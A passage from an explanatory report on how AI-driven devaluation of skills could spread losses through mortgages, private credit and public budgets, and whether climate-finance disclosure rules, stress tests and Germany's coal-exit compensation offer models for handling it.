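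Mortgages are much larger, but the house protects the lender. Suppose a product manager who earns $180,000 buys a house for $800,000 with 20% down and borrows $640,000. At 6.5% interest she pays about $4,000 a month. If she loses her job and can only find one that pays $45,000, the payments exceed her entire pay, and she has to sell. The table assumes selling costs of 6% of the price.

| House prices | Sale proceeds | She loses | The lender loses |
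|---|---|---|---|
| Fall 10% | $677,000 | $123,000 | Nothing |
| Fall 30% | $526,000 | $160,000 | $114,000 |

Pay and house prices both have to fall a long way before a mortgage lender loses money. This is most likely for recent buyers in cities where many employers cut the same kind of work. Banks tend to keep the largest mortgages, while Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the mortgage companies that the federal government rescued in 2008, bear much of the risk on ordinary ones.

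Private credit means loans to companies from investment funds instead of banks. It is the part of the credit system where AI has already caused visible strain, because many of these funds lent to software companies. Abrams reports that UBS, which estimates that AI could disrupt 25% to 35% of this market, thinks defaults could reach 13% in a severe case. If 13% of a $2.5 trillion market defaulted and lenders recovered half their money, they would lose about $160 billion. That would be painful, but it is less than a fifth of what software shareholders lost in two weeks in early 2026.

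A company's private equity owners lose money before its lenders do. Two private equity firms bought the customer-service software company Zendesk for $10.2 billion in 2022, borrowing $5 billion of the price against its subscription revenue. If the company were now worth $2.9 billion, the owners would lose their whole $5.2 billion and the lenders would lose $2.1 billion. Pension funds and insurers invest with both the owners and the lenders, so their members and customers could bear some of the loss, including a nurse whose own job is not exposed to AI.

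Governments are exposed to all of this at once because they tax pay, guarantee loans and support people out of work. They also lose revenue when income moves from pay to profits. If taxes take 30% of pay and 21% of company profits, a $100 billion shift from pay to profits reduces tax revenue by $9 billion, before counting any tax on dividends. Abrams warns that government debt could come under pressure if revenue shrinks while demand for social spending grows.

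### The Citrini scenario

Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), which helped to unsettle share prices in February, combines these channels in one story. It is written as a memo from June 2028, when American unemployment has reached 10.2% and the S&P 500 has fallen 38% from its peak. Citrini calls it "a scenario, not a prediction", and the figures for 2027 and 2028 are fictional.

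In the story, companies replace office staff with AI agents and spend part of the savings on more AI. A firm that used to spend $100 million on staff and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million and $20 million. Because its total costs fall, weaker sales do not slow its AI purchases. The people it lays off take worse-paid jobs, where they push down other workers' pay, and everyone spends less. Companies whose sales suffer then cut more staff. Zendesk defaults, and lenders value its debt at 58 cents on the dollar. Losses on such loans reach life insurers, which had invested the savings of people who bought annuities. By the end, investors start to doubt that even borrowers with excellent credit will repay their mortgages.

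The story holds only if AI can also do the jobs that displaced workers would move to, the owners of AI companies and data centres spend little of what they gain, governments act late or too weakly, and lower interest rates do little to help. Citrini also supposes that a 2% fall in white-collar employment cuts discretionary spending by 3% to 4%, because high earners account for so much of that spending. Abrams quotes the same figures as the result of "one study", but they are part of the fiction in Citrini's memo, which gives no calculation for them.

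Even the house price falls in Citrini's fictional scenario are too small to cause a mortgage crisis. Prices fall by 11% in San Francisco, 9% in Seattle and 8% in Austin, and on the arithmetic above, the household would bear nearly all of a loss that size. Citrini acknowledges that the mortgage crisis has not happened by June 2028 in its scenario and would require prices to keep falling.

### What economists replied

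Most economists who responded thought the story left out much of the economy. In *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, the economist Brian Albrecht objects that Citrini describes the layoffs but not what happens to prices and demand when the work becomes much cheaper. A customer who pays less for legal work has money left for something else. Marginal Revolution's *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (2026) argues that there would be no such problem, because fast progress would give people remarkable new things to buy. Brad DeLong, quoted in the newsletter Very Serious, called the leap from good news to bad "a conjuring trick, not an argument".

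According to *Everything is (going to be) awesome*, the economist Noah Smith complained that without an explicit model nobody can see which assumptions produce the collapse, and Gerard MacDonell pointed out that production generates income. In *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story* (Smith, 2026), Smith adds that governments would know how to respond if AI did crash the economy.

The most detailed reply came from Citadel Securities, a large trading firm. As Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, its strategist Frank Flight noted that job ads for software engineers had risen 11% in a year and that daily use of AI at work was stable. He also expected the cost of computing to limit the spiral, because companies trying to replace office workers everywhere at once would bid up the price of computing power until people were cheaper for some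 tasks. Marginal Revolution's *More on the economics of AGI* (2026) quotes Citadel's list of what a lasting slump would require: much faster adoption, almost complete replacement of labour, no government response, hardly any new investment, and unlimited growth in computing power.

Payroll data so far support Citrini's critics. Citrini's scenario had the first wave of layoffs starting in early 2026, but in June 2026 employment in the fifth of American occupations most exposed to AI was still 4% higher than when ChatGPT appeared.

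Still, the slump does not need conditions as extreme as Citadel's. Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, provide the explicit model that Smith found missing. Their economy has workers, who spend everything they earn, and capitalists, who save more of each extra dollar as they get richer. AI raises the share of tasks that machines do, *J*, which in this model is also the share of income that goes to capital. All output has to be bought by someone, so if *C* is what capitalists consume and *I* is investment,

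$$Y = (1 - J)\,Y + C + I \quad\text{and therefore}\quad Y = \frac{C + I}{J}$$

If *J* rises from 40% to 44% while *C* and *I* stay the same, output *Y* falls by about 9%, although the economy could now produce more. To prevent this, capitalists' consumption and investment together have to rise by 10%. Production does generate income in this model, as MacDonell says, but some of that income goes to people who don't spend it. Citadel argues that Citrini's argument requires owners of capital to spend nothing. In Fornaro and Wolf's model, it is enough that they spend less than workers do and that policy does not make up the difference.

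Policy would usually respond to a slump, and they stress that they are not predicting one. A central bank that cuts interest rates can raise investment enough to turn the slump into a boom, but it would face two difficulties. At first, keeping everyone employed requires real pay to fall. Employers rarely cut wages in money terms, so prices have to rise instead, and the bank must tolerate inflation. Later, workers' weak spending could push the interest rate needed for full employment below zero, and the bank cannot cut its rate that far. Their results fit Smith's view that a remedy exists, though it may require more than the central bank.

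Workers could also lose for a long time without any crash. Lichtenberg reports that the analyst Paul Kedrosky raised the "Engels' pause", the economist Robert Allen's name for the decades around 1800 when British output per head grew but wages stagnated. Allen thinks Britain and the United States have been in another since the early 1970s.

The replies to Citrini are mostly about total spending, so they offer little reassurance to a fund that lent to a software company. The company can default even in a booming economy if customers stop renewing their subscriptions. In a boom, however, the fund's other borrowers would probably be doing well, and workers the software company laid off could more easily keep paying their mortgages.

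## Would climate finance's disclosure rules and stress tests work for AI?

Nobody has traced who bears the losses when AI devalues skills, partly because employers publish little about which work they are giving to AI. Climate regulators faced a similar shortage of information a decade ago and developed two tools in response. Disclosure rules require companies to report how the move to a low-carbon economy could affect them, and stress tests estimate how much banks and insurers would lose if that move went badly. Governments could adapt both tools to AI, but regulators designed them for investors and lenders, and most of the loss from a devalued skill falls on the worker.

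### What climate rules ask of a company

In his 2015 speech at Lloyd's, Carney proposed that companies report their climate risks in a common format. The Financial Stability Board, an international committee of regulators that he chaired, set up the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD) later that year. The task force published recommendations under four headings in 2017. The right-hand column below is a guess at what the same headings would mean for an insurer that automates its claims work.

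| Heading | A power company reports | An insurer might report |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Who on the board oversees climate risk | Who approves plans to automate work |
| Strategy | What a carbon price would do to its plants | What automated claims handling would do to its staff and costs |
| Risk management | How it finds and ranks climate risks | How it checks that it can still handle claims after cutting staff |
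| Metrics and targets | Tonnes emitted, and by when it will cut them | No agreed measure |

In 2023, the International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB) turned the recommendations into a standard called IFRS S2. The ISSB is a sister body of the board that writes accounting rules for most countries outside the United States. Companies must follow IFRS S2 where national law adopts it. Around 40 jurisdictions plan to use the ISSB's standards, according to the IFRS Foundation's *Update on ISSB technical activities* (2026). IFRS S2 requires a company to report the amount and percentage of its assets or business activities that are vulnerable to transition risk, which is close to reporting how much of the business could become stranded.

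The best-known figure in a climate report is the company's emissions. A company adds up the emissions from what it burns itself (scope 1), from the electricity it buys (scope 2) and from its suppliers and customers (scope 3). It converts other gases into their equivalent in carbon dioxide:

$$\text{CO}_2\text{e} = \sum_g m_g \times GWP_g$$

Here *m* is the mass of each gas *g*, and *GWP* is its warming effect relative to carbon dioxide, usually over a century. Methane's *GWP* is about 28, so a company that emits 1,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide and leaks 10 tonnes of methane reports 1,280 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. The same tonne can appear in several reports, because a power station's scope 1 emissions are also its customers' scope 2 emissions. A bank that provides a tenth of a company's finance counts a tenth of the company's emissions as its own.

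IFRS S2 also requires scenario analysis, which means working out how the business would do in different futures. For example, a coal plant might emit a tonne of carbon dioxide for each megawatt-hour it sells, and earn $25 per megawatt-hour after fuel and upkeep. If the price of electricity stays the same, a carbon price of $20 a tonne would leave it $5 per megawatt-hour, and a carbon price of $50 would close it. Two companies with identical plants will therefore report very different risks if one assumes $20 and the other assumes $50.

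A transition plan sets out how a company intends to respond to climate risks, including dates, spending and plant closures. IFRS S2 requires a company to describe its plan if it has one, but does not require it to make one. Transition plans may be the most valuable part of the toolkit for workers, since a published closing date tells them when demand for their skills is likely to fall, which they normally don't know. An insurer could similarly publish how many claims handlers it expects to need in each of the next ten years. People deciding whether to train as claims handlers would then know what to expect, and less of their human capital could be stranded later.

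### Did disclosure change what investors did?

The best test of disclosure rules comes from France. From January 2016, Article 173 of the country's energy transition law required insurers, pension funds and asset managers to report each year on their exposure to climate risk and what they were doing about it. The law did not cover banks, and no other euro-area country had a similar rule before 2019. *Showing off cleaner hands* (Mésonnier and Nguyen, 2021) therefore compares the French insurers and funds with French banks, to account for influences on all of French finance, and with insurers and funds in other countries, to account for influences on their industry. Any remaining difference is probably the effect of the law.

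The study used central bank records of every bond and share that euro-area investors held from late 2013 to 2019, including 15,523 securities from fossil fuel companies. After the law took effect, the French investors' fossil fuel holdings fell by 39%, or about €28 billion, relative to the comparison group. These investors were also less likely to hold a given fossil fuel security. The effect was about twice as large for coal and unconventional fuels, such as oil sands, as for ordinary oil and gas. Extra tests confirmed that investors had sold securities and that the fall did not merely reflect lower prices.

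This is a large response to a mild law, which let investors choose their own methods and explain omissions instead of reporting. But the €28 billion was only about 0.6% of what fossil fuel companies had raised in the markets. Euro-area investors as a whole held about €600 billion of these companies' securities in September 2019, or roughly 12%. Other investors bought what the French investors sold, and holdings across all euro-area financial institutions rose from €377 billion in 2013 to €488 billion in 2019. If some of the buyers were in the comparison group, the 39% overstates how much the French investors themselves cut. The French investors also cut their holdings of issuers outside the euro area 3.5 times as much as their holdings of issuers inside it.

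Disclosure rules for the emitters themselves may do more to cut emissions. Mésonnier and Nguyen cite a study by Downar and colleagues that found emissions fell significantly after Britain required listed companies to report them.

The French result raises a problem for AI, because the same kind of disclosure could speed up job cuts. A fossil fuel company's exposure to the transition is bad news for its shareholders, so an investor who learns about it has a reason to sell. An investor who learns that a company could automate half its payroll may well buy, since markets have so far tended to favour companies that can manage with fewer recruits. Disclosure would still help people who need the information for other reasons, such as students, colleges, unions and state governments, but a rule for them would look different from a rule for investors.

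### How the climate rules retreated

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, adopted a climate disclosure rule in March 2024. It had already dropped a proposal to make companies report the emissions of their suppliers and customers. Businesses and Republican-led states sued anyway. The SEC suspended the rule within a month and, under new leadership, stopped defending it in court in March 2025.

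Voluntary promises did no better. Members of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, formed with UN backing in 2021, promised to cut the emissions they finance to net zero by 2050. Republican politicians accused such groups of breaking antitrust law. The six largest American banks left between December 2024 and January 2025, several big European banks followed, and the alliance closed in October 2025. The EU requires reporting by law, but negotiators agreed in December 2025 to limit the requirement to companies with more than 1,000 employees and over €450 million in turnover, which exempts most of the companies the original law would have covered.

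Climate reporting had an agreed method of counting emissions, dating from 2001, and the support of a broad international treaty, but a disclosure rule on AI and jobs would start with neither. The rule would probably last longer if it used data that employers already give to tax and labour authorities, because repealing it would then save them little.

### What companies must report about their workers

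Since 2024, the ISSB has been studying whether to write rules on the workforce, which it calls human capital. *Research findings on the necessity and feasibility of standard-setting* (2025), a staff paper for the board's December meeting, reports clear evidence that investors need better figures on staff turnover, on the make-up of the workforce by sex, age and ethnicity, and on types of contract. In the staff's sample of companies, 38% already reported a turnover rate and 83% reported figures on gender.

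The staff found a weaker case for a standard on "workforce transitions", the part that matters most for AI. It covers how many employees a company has retrained, moved or dismissed during a major change. The staff called the evidence that investors need this information mixed, and thought a standard would be difficult to write because other frameworks offer so little to build on. They added that investors' interest in AI's effects on the workforce had risen significantly during the research.

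There is also no workforce counterpart to the TCFD. The ISSB's *Staff’s approach to understanding and organising human capital concepts* describes the field as "a patchwork of approaches" whose terms often conflict. In December 2025 the board made no decision on human capital, but on the same day it voted to start writing requirements on nature (ISSB, 2025). In April 2026 it tentatively decided to issue even those as a practice statement, which companies need not follow to claim compliance. On 19 November 2026 the board discussed what the main human capital terms should mean and again made no decisions. Its next step is still to choose the project's direction, which its work plan had scheduled for the second half of 2026.

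The EU's standard on a company's own workforce, ESRS S1, fits the problem better because European rules require a company to report how it affects people as well as how people affect its profits. A worker's loss therefore counts even if shareholders gain. ESRS S1 covers training, working conditions and the make-up of the workforce. It also expects companies to consider how moving to greener operations, including any restructuring, affects workers. GRI, whose voluntary standards many large companies use, is drafting one called Significant Changes for Workers, which covers consultation, redeployment, retraining and dismissal. Neither standard clearly treats AI as a cause of such changes, according to the World Benchmarking Alliance's *Closing the workforce blind spot in corporate AI governance* (2026).

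American rules require less. Since 2020 the SEC has required listed companies to describe their human capital in annual reports, including the number of employees and any measures management uses to run the business, to the extent that this information is material to investors. The SEC did not define human capital, and each company chooses its own measures. A company that automates a department can comply by reporting its total headcount.

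Companies rarely discuss AI's effects on their workers unless they are required to. The World Benchmarking Alliance, a non-profit that ranks large companies on social issues, read what 200 of the most influential technology companies had published about AI and found that 77 had AI principles, up from 52 in 2023. Only 26 mentioned the workforce in connection with AI, 13 linked AI to retraining, and one, Deutsche Telekom, acknowledged that AI might displace jobs. Companies mostly described employees as users of AI tools.

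These companies sell AI or depend heavily on it, so they have more to say than most but perhaps also more reason to avoid the subject. Those that base their AI principles on outside guidance would also find little in it about work. Fewer than one in five AI ethics guidelines mention international labour standards, according to an International Labour Organization paper covered in Human Resources Director's *AI ethics guidelines overlook labour standards, ILO paper finds* (2026).

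### What New York employers answered

New York requires companies to notify the state before a mass layoff. Since March 2025, the form has included a checkbox for whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed, and employers that tick it must name the technology. HR Grapevine's *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs* (2026) reports that more than 160 companies, including Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, filed notices over the following eleven months and none ticked the box. The count was still zero after a full year, according to Giella's *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (2026).

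Employers give a different answer when they announce job cuts publicly. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas tracks American employers' announcements and the reasons they give. Employers blamed AI for 54,694 cuts in the first eleven months of 2025 and for 142,393 in the same months of 2026, or 21% of all cuts announced in the 2026 period. New York has about 6% of American jobs, so if the AI-attributed cuts of 2025 were spread evenly across jobs, about 3,300 would have been in the state.

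The National Law Review gives two possible explanations for the zero: AI is not contributing to mass layoffs in New York, or employers are not reporting it. Both may be partly true, since employers can please investors by announcing AI layoffs but would attract only unwelcome attention by ticking the box. The state's question also leaves room for doubt. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer whom Giella quotes, says employers need clear guidance on what counts and whether they must answer, and that until then "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox". However, *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs* (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025), written by lawyers who advise employers, describes the box as mandatory.

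Even honest answers would miss most of what has happened so far. SHRM's *NY Proposes AI Layoff Disclosure Rule Under WARN Act* notes that the notices cover only mass layoffs. In New York that means at least 25 full-time employees who make up a third of a site's workforce, or 250 in total. An insurer with 1,000 claims handlers that stopped hiring and lost 13% of them each year would have 757 after two years, without having to file a notice. The effect attributed to AI in the payroll data appears in hiring freezes like this one, though AI may not be the cause.

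Other states are copying the idea with the same gap. California's SB 951, which Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, requires employers to disclose when AI or other automation causes a mass layoff, relocation or termination. The law leaves the size thresholds, the 60 days' notice and the penalties unchanged, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026). It takes effect in July 2027, after which the state will publish a quarterly summary of technological displacement. Connecticut has had a similar requirement since October 2026.

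US Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in 2025. Under the bill, the Department of Labor would collect figures on layoffs caused by AI from both companies and federal agencies, and publish the totals. Members of both parties introduced a House version in June 2026. Representative Sara Jacobs, one of its sponsors, says the data would also cover hiring and retraining. Neither chamber had passed the bill by early December 2026.

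The AI Labor Information Act, a New York bill, goes furthest. It would require listed companies and businesses with more than 50 employees to report each year how many people AI had displaced, how many hours it had cut or added, how many jobs it had created, and how many posts they had chosen not to refill because of it. The last figure would capture the insurer's hiring freeze. Both houses approved the bill in June 2026 (Post-Journal, *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement*, 2026), and in late August its sponsors were still urging Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it (New York State Senate, *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act*, 2026, which lists the data the bill would collect).

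Under all of these rules, the employer decides what AI caused. Experts quoted in Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026) think AI may change people's tasks more than it causes mass unemployment, and a count of lost jobs would not measure changes in tasks.

### Why AI has no equivalent of a tonne of carbon

A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet by the same amount whoever emits it, so regulators can add up and compare emissions across companies and set a price on them. Auditors can also check the figures against fuel bills. None of the obvious measures of AI's effect on work has these properties.

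Exposed payroll, the share of a company's wages that goes to people whose tasks AI could do, is easy to calculate, but it does not show whether anyone will be worse off. A company that employs accounting clerks and one that employs inventory clerks might both report that 40% of their payroll is exposed, even though earlier software raised pay for accounting clerks and lowered it for inventory clerks. The sum of their exposed payrolls would have no clear meaning.

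Spending on AI fails as a measure of how much work a company has automated, because the price of AI keeps changing. A company that switches to a model at a tenth of the price can automate twice as much work and still report an 80% fall in spending.

Jobs lost to AI are hard to measure because the number depends on what would have happened otherwise. Suppose an employer's sales fall in the year it adopts AI, and it cuts 100 jobs. Either change alone would have led it to cut 60. If managers count the fall in sales first, they attribute 40 cuts to AI, and if they count AI first, they attribute 60. They could honestly report either number, or avoid both by attributing the cuts to a reorganisation.

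Carbon accounting also relies on conventions and estimates, however. A tonne of methane counts as 28 tonnes of carbon dioxide over a century but more than 80 over twenty years, so the 10-tonne leak in the earlier example could add 280 tonnes to the report or more than 800. Regulators chose a century by convention. Much of scope 3 is estimated from industry averages. Labour authorities could also pick a convention, for instance that any post an employer closes within a year of automating its main task counts as displaced. The rule would be somewhat arbitrary, but all employers would use the same one.

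It may be better to stop asking employers about causes and have them report plain facts about staff, hiring and pay, along with the date they put an AI system into use. Article 173 let investors choose their own methods, which made their reports hard to compare. Mésonnier and Nguyen instead used a separate register of who owned what and estimated the law's effect by comparison. Researchers could do the same for AI if they had these facts from employers, which the Danish study had and the American payroll studies lack.

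### A set of disclosures, and how to game it

The World Benchmarking Alliance would add AI to existing workforce standards. It wants companies to report expected changes in jobs, the number of roles affected in each function, spending on retraining and redeployment, and who makes decisions about AI and staff. It also wants employers to notify the labour authority before large AI deployments. The list below keeps most of these proposals but replaces judgments with information that outsiders can check.

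| What a company would report | How it could game the figure | A possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Staff, pay, hires and leavers by occupation and age group, every quarter | Give exposed jobs new titles | Official occupation codes, compared with payroll tax records |
| Work it buys from contractors and outsourcing firms, by type | Buy a finished service at a fixed price, so that no hours appear | Reports from large suppliers about their own staff |
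| Posts it closed after someone left | Abolish the post just before the person leaves | The change in total staff doing that work |
| AI systems that take over more than a set number of paid hours a year, with start dates | Split one system into several, or call it assistance | Review by staff representatives |
| Pay of moved and dismissed staff a year later | Put people in temporary posts that end in the thirteenth month | Tax records for three years |
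| Expected staff in each type of work for five years, under scenarios that the regulator sets | Publish a range too wide to be wrong | Last year's forecast printed beside the result |

Suppose an insurer needs 600 fewer people to handle claims. It ends its contracts for 200 outsourced agents, leaves 250 posts empty and lays off 150 of the 2,000 employees at its main site. New York would receive no layoff notice, because 150 is under both thresholds. A rule that covered every layoff would record at most 150 cuts, and only if the insurer blamed AI for them. The quarterly staff figures would show a drop of 400, and adding the contractors would bring the total to 600. Only the layoff count depends on the insurer's opinion about the cause.

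Contractors would be the hardest part of AI disclosure, because a company could keep exposed jobs out of its reports by outsourcing them. Climate reporting has the same weakness, since a company that sells a coal plant reports lower emissions even though the plant keeps running under its new owner. Scope 3 reporting exists partly to deal with this. An AI equivalent would have to cover work done by contractors, which for an American bank might include a call centre in Cebu that no American regulator can inspect.

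Employers would object to publishing staffing forecasts, with some reason. Rivals could read their plans, and the employees with the best prospects elsewhere might leave before the company had replaced them. The regulator could deal with the first objection by publishing totals for each industry and region, as New York's bill proposes. There is no good answer to the second, because the early warning that helps workers protect their human capital also gives them time to leave.

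The quarterly staff figures would be the most useful item. They would also be the cheapest to disclose, because large employers already have them on their payroll systems. The five-year forecasts would probably be poor at first, but they would be public, so a labour court or a union could ask a company why its forecast had been wrong.

### How climate stress tests work

An ordinary bank stress test imagines a recession and asks whether the banks would survive it. A climate test replaces the recession with a path for climate policy and temperature. The supervisor usually starts with a carbon price, works out what it would do to output and profits in each industry, and has banks estimate which borrowers would stop repaying. The expected loss on a group of loans is

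$$EL = PD \times LGD \times EAD$$

where *PD* is the probability of default, *LGD* is the share of the loan the bank loses after a default, and *EAD* is the amount it has lent. If a bank has lent £1 billion to steelmakers, loses half of each loan that fails, and expects a carbon price to raise the yearly chance of default from 1% to 4%, its expected loss rises from £5 million to £20 million a year.

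Most of the scenarios come from the Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group that eight central banks and supervisors founded in 2017. They include orderly and disorderly transitions and a "hot house world" in which governments do little more than they do now. The Federal Reserve left the group in January 2025. That May the NGFS published shorter scenarios covering about five years, including one in which policy tightens without warning.

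The Bank of England ran its exercise in 2021 and published the results in May 2022. It gave the largest British banks and insurers three thirty-year scenarios, in which governments acted early, waited until 2031, or took no further action and let warming reach 3.3°C. The firms had to assume that they kept the same loans and investments throughout. They reported a drag on annual profits of roughly 10% to 15% on average, with the lowest costs when governments acted early. The Bank concluded that the firms could probably absorb this, and did not use the results to set their capital requirements. Customers would bear some of the burden, as banks planned to lend less to carbon-intensive businesses and insurers planned to charge more for homes likely to flood, or stop covering them.

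The European Central Bank's 2022 climate stress test put losses at about €70 billion for 41 banks in its short-term scenarios, a figure the ECB said understated the risk. Around 60% of the banks it examined had no system for testing climate risk. Perhaps the most lasting benefit of these exercises was that they made banks find out what they did not know about their borrowers, such as how much energy a mortgaged house uses.

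Critics have mostly called the results too mild. British actuaries argued in 2023 that the models left out tipping points, such as the collapse of an ice sheet, and that their small projected losses gave false comfort. Holding a bank's loans fixed for thirty years is also unrealistic when many business loans last five. The estimates can also be too high. In 2024 the NGFS adopted a study in *Nature* that forecast very large damage from warming, and its projected losses rose sharply. Other researchers then showed that much of the forecast damage came from faulty data for one country, Uzbekistan. Excluding Uzbekistan cut the forecast loss of world output by 2100 from 62% to 23%. The journal retracted the paper in December 2025.

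### A stress test for AI

In its AI scenario for 2026, the IMF tested what would happen if AI disappointed. In its January forecast, it estimated that a moderate fall in AI companies' share prices, together with tighter credit, would lower global growth that year by about 0.4 percentage points. This is worth testing, but skills exposed to automation would largely keep their value in such a scenario. Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr came closer to the subject in a May 2025 speech, describing one future in which AI changes work gradually and another in which it transforms the economy, but he did not estimate losses for either.

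A supervisor testing for job displacement would need an equivalent of the carbon price. One candidate is the cost of having AI do an hour of each occupation's work. People can observe it for some tasks, it could fall slowly in an orderly scenario and suddenly in a disorderly one, and it would let everyone run the same test. The supervisor would still have to guess how quickly employers respond, and the results would depend on that guess as heavily as Gupta and Kumar's city scores and the Citrini memo depended on theirs.

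Banks would need to know how their borrowers earn their income. A mortgage file usually records the borrower's occupation at the time of application, which may be fifteen years out of date, and a lender to a company may not know how much of the company's revenue comes from work that AI could do. Ordinary bank stress tests do not cover private credit funds, although strain has already appeared in their lending to software companies.

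A larger problem is that a bank stress test would measure the bank's losses and miss those of workers, which could be much larger. Suppose a bank holds $10 billion of mortgages of $400,000 each, a fifth of them to people in highly exposed occupations. In a severe scenario, one in ten of those 5,000 borrowers loses their job, a third of the 500 default, and house prices fall 30%. If every borrower put 20% down and selling a home costs 6% of its price, the bank loses about 18% of each defaulted loan, or $12 million in total. That is about 0.12% of its mortgages, so it passes easily. If the 500 borrowers earned $100,000 a year and each lost 2.8 years of pay, as men laid off in bad recessions did, they would lose $140 million, not counting any losses on their homes.

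A supervisor could correctly report that the banking system was safe, but a test of public budgets would measure the real losses more closely. Tax revenue falls as soon as pay does, while a lender loses money only after a household has used up its savings and home equity. A finance ministry could apply the same scenarios to income tax, unemployment insurance and student loans. It could also use tax records to estimate how many households in each region would run out of savings under those scenarios, and how soon, though the results would depend heavily on how much government help it assumed they would receive.

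## Which transition programmes worked, and would they work here?

Governments have dealt with earlier transitions by paying the owners of stranded assets, helping workers retire or change jobs, and investing in the regions that lost the work. Germany is doing all three as it closes its coal industry, and it publishes the sums, so it is the best case for comparing them. Evidence on whether such help raises workers' earnings comes mainly from the United States, where economists could compare people who qualified for a programme with similar people who narrowly missed out.

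### Paying the owners

A German law of 2020 ends coal power by 2038 at the latest. It entitles RWE to €2.6 billion and LEAG to €1.75 billion for closing their lignite plants early. (Lignite is a soft brown coal burned close to the mine.) The European Commission, which must approve such subsidies, pointed out that the law names both companies and the amount for each. LEAG's plants will close in 2028, 2029, 2035 and 2038, according to Clean Energy Wire.

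Only part of the money compensates for stranded value. World Energy reports that about €1.2 billion of LEAG's share covers the social costs of the exit and repurposing its opencast mines, while about €550 million covers lost earnings. The Commission had doubts and opened an investigation in 2021. Lost earnings are hard to estimate because they depend on electricity and carbon prices in the 2030s, and at some prices the plants would have closed anyway. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission approves up to €1.75 billion German measure to support LEAG* explains that an approved formula will determine the amount. Even for a power station with a written schedule, the size of the loss depends on a guess about what the owner could have expected to earn.

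Negotiating directly with RWE and LEAG was probably expensive. They stand to receive about €250,000 per megawatt for roughly 17 gigawatts. Owners of hard-coal plants had to bid against one another for closure payments, and in the first auction, in 2020, the government paid €317 million to close 4.8 gigawatts, or about €66,000 per megawatt. Some of the money for RWE and LEAG, however, pays for restoring mines, which hard-coal plants don't have.

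In return, the government got closing dates, and both companies gave up their right to sue. It may have paid more than it needed to. The Netherlands banned coal power from 2030 without compensation, and in 2022 a Dutch court rejected claims by RWE and another owner, Uniper.

### Early retirement for coal workers

German coal workers who lose their jobs at 58 or older can claim an "adjustment payment" until their pension starts, and retiring early does not reduce the pension. Revierwende (2024), a trade union project in the coal regions, explains that a young worker whose unit is closing can move to a post elsewhere in the company while an older worker there retires in his place. The company can then absorb the closure of one site through retirements across all of them.

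The government set aside €5 billion for these payments, about €1.6 billion of it for opencast lignite mining, which employs around 10,000 people, including those at service firms. The rest is for power stations and hard coal. Individual claims are hard to budget for even with a published timetable. In 2025, according to a Bundestag notice, the economy ministry needed permission to commit another €22 million to keep approving payments for people who had already received notice.

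Haywood, Janser and Koch asked whether early retirement was a good use of the money. They used social security records of all 140,000 people who had worked in lignite mining for at least six consecutive months between 1975 and 2017 to estimate which other jobs miners could get and what they would earn over the rest of their lives. MCC's *Der Kohleausstieg lässt sich billiger organisieren als in Deutschland praktiziert* (2024) summarises the study. The last column below is the total divided by 10,000 workers.

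| Mining ends | Total loss to workers without help | Average per worker |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | €4.2 billion | €420,000 |
| 2030 | €2.2 billion | €220,000 |
| 2038 | €1.5 billion | €150,000 |

Most of the loss comes from moving to lower-paid, less secure jobs, and only a small part comes from unemployment. Middle-aged workers therefore lose the most, because they have already reached a high wage and would have kept it for many years. Early retirement gives them nothing. If mining ends in 2038, early retirement also costs more than the whole loss it is meant to relieve, largely because it replaces pensions that the companies would otherwise have paid. Some of the money for workers is therefore in effect a second payment to the owners.

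The researchers compared this with wage insurance. For five years, the state would top up the pay of anyone who took a worse-paid job outside coal to what they earned before. They estimate that this would cost €0.6 billion, keep people in work longer and bring the total loss close to zero. The estimate comes from a simulation that assumes employers outside coal keep hiring. MCC notes that Lusatia, LEAG's home region, is short of skilled workers, so the assumption is reasonable there.

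### Forty billion euros for the coal regions

The regions get by far the largest sum, up to €41.09 billion by 2038. States and municipalities choose projects worth up to €15.09 billion, and the federal government runs the rest.

The programme has paid out its money slowly. IWH's *Gutachten zu Kohlemilliarden* (2025), which reports an evaluation by two economic institutes hired by the government, found that the government had committed €24.8 billion to projects by the end of 2024 but had paid out only €2.2 billion, more than four years after the programme began. Progress has also been slow in the part that the states run in the lignite regions. The federal government had confirmed 395 projects there, of which 225 had begun and 16, worth €18.5 million in total, were complete (Bundesregierung, 2025).

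Of the €20.4 billion that the institutes could assign to a purpose, 37% is for transport, 37% for research and development, and 6% for education. The evaluators have found no measurable effect so far, except from a few well-advanced projects, and they expect one to take some time. They think the mix of spending is sensible, since other studies usually find that transport links and research raise growth and employment. But they also found that the working-age population in Lusatia and parts of central Germany would be shrinking even without the coal exit, and recommend spending more on education and on attracting workers. IWH's *Neue Datenbank zu Kohlemilliarden* (2026) describes the public database in which the institute has published the spending data since April 2026.

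Regional subsidies have worked elsewhere, at least for small firms. Criscuolo, Martin, Overman and Van Reenen studied British grants to manufacturers in poorer areas, using changes in EU rules that raised the maximum subsidy rate in some areas and lowered it in others. When the maximum rose by 10 percentage points, manufacturing employment in the area rose by about 10%. All of the gain came from small firms. Large companies took the money without hiring extra workers, which matters for a town hoping to replace one big employer with another.

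### Spending per job

In its 2019 report, Germany's coal commission counted about 20,000 jobs in lignite mines and power stations, and about 60,000 including suppliers and the local businesses where coal workers spend their pay. The table shows each sum of money divided by the number of jobs it relates to.

| Money | Working | Per job |
|---|---|---|
| RWE and LEAG | €4.35 billion ÷ 20,000 | €217,500 |
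| Early retirement, lignite mining | €1.6 billion ÷ 10,000 | €160,000 |
| Wage insurance, if Germany had chosen it | €0.6 billion ÷ 10,000 | €60,000 |
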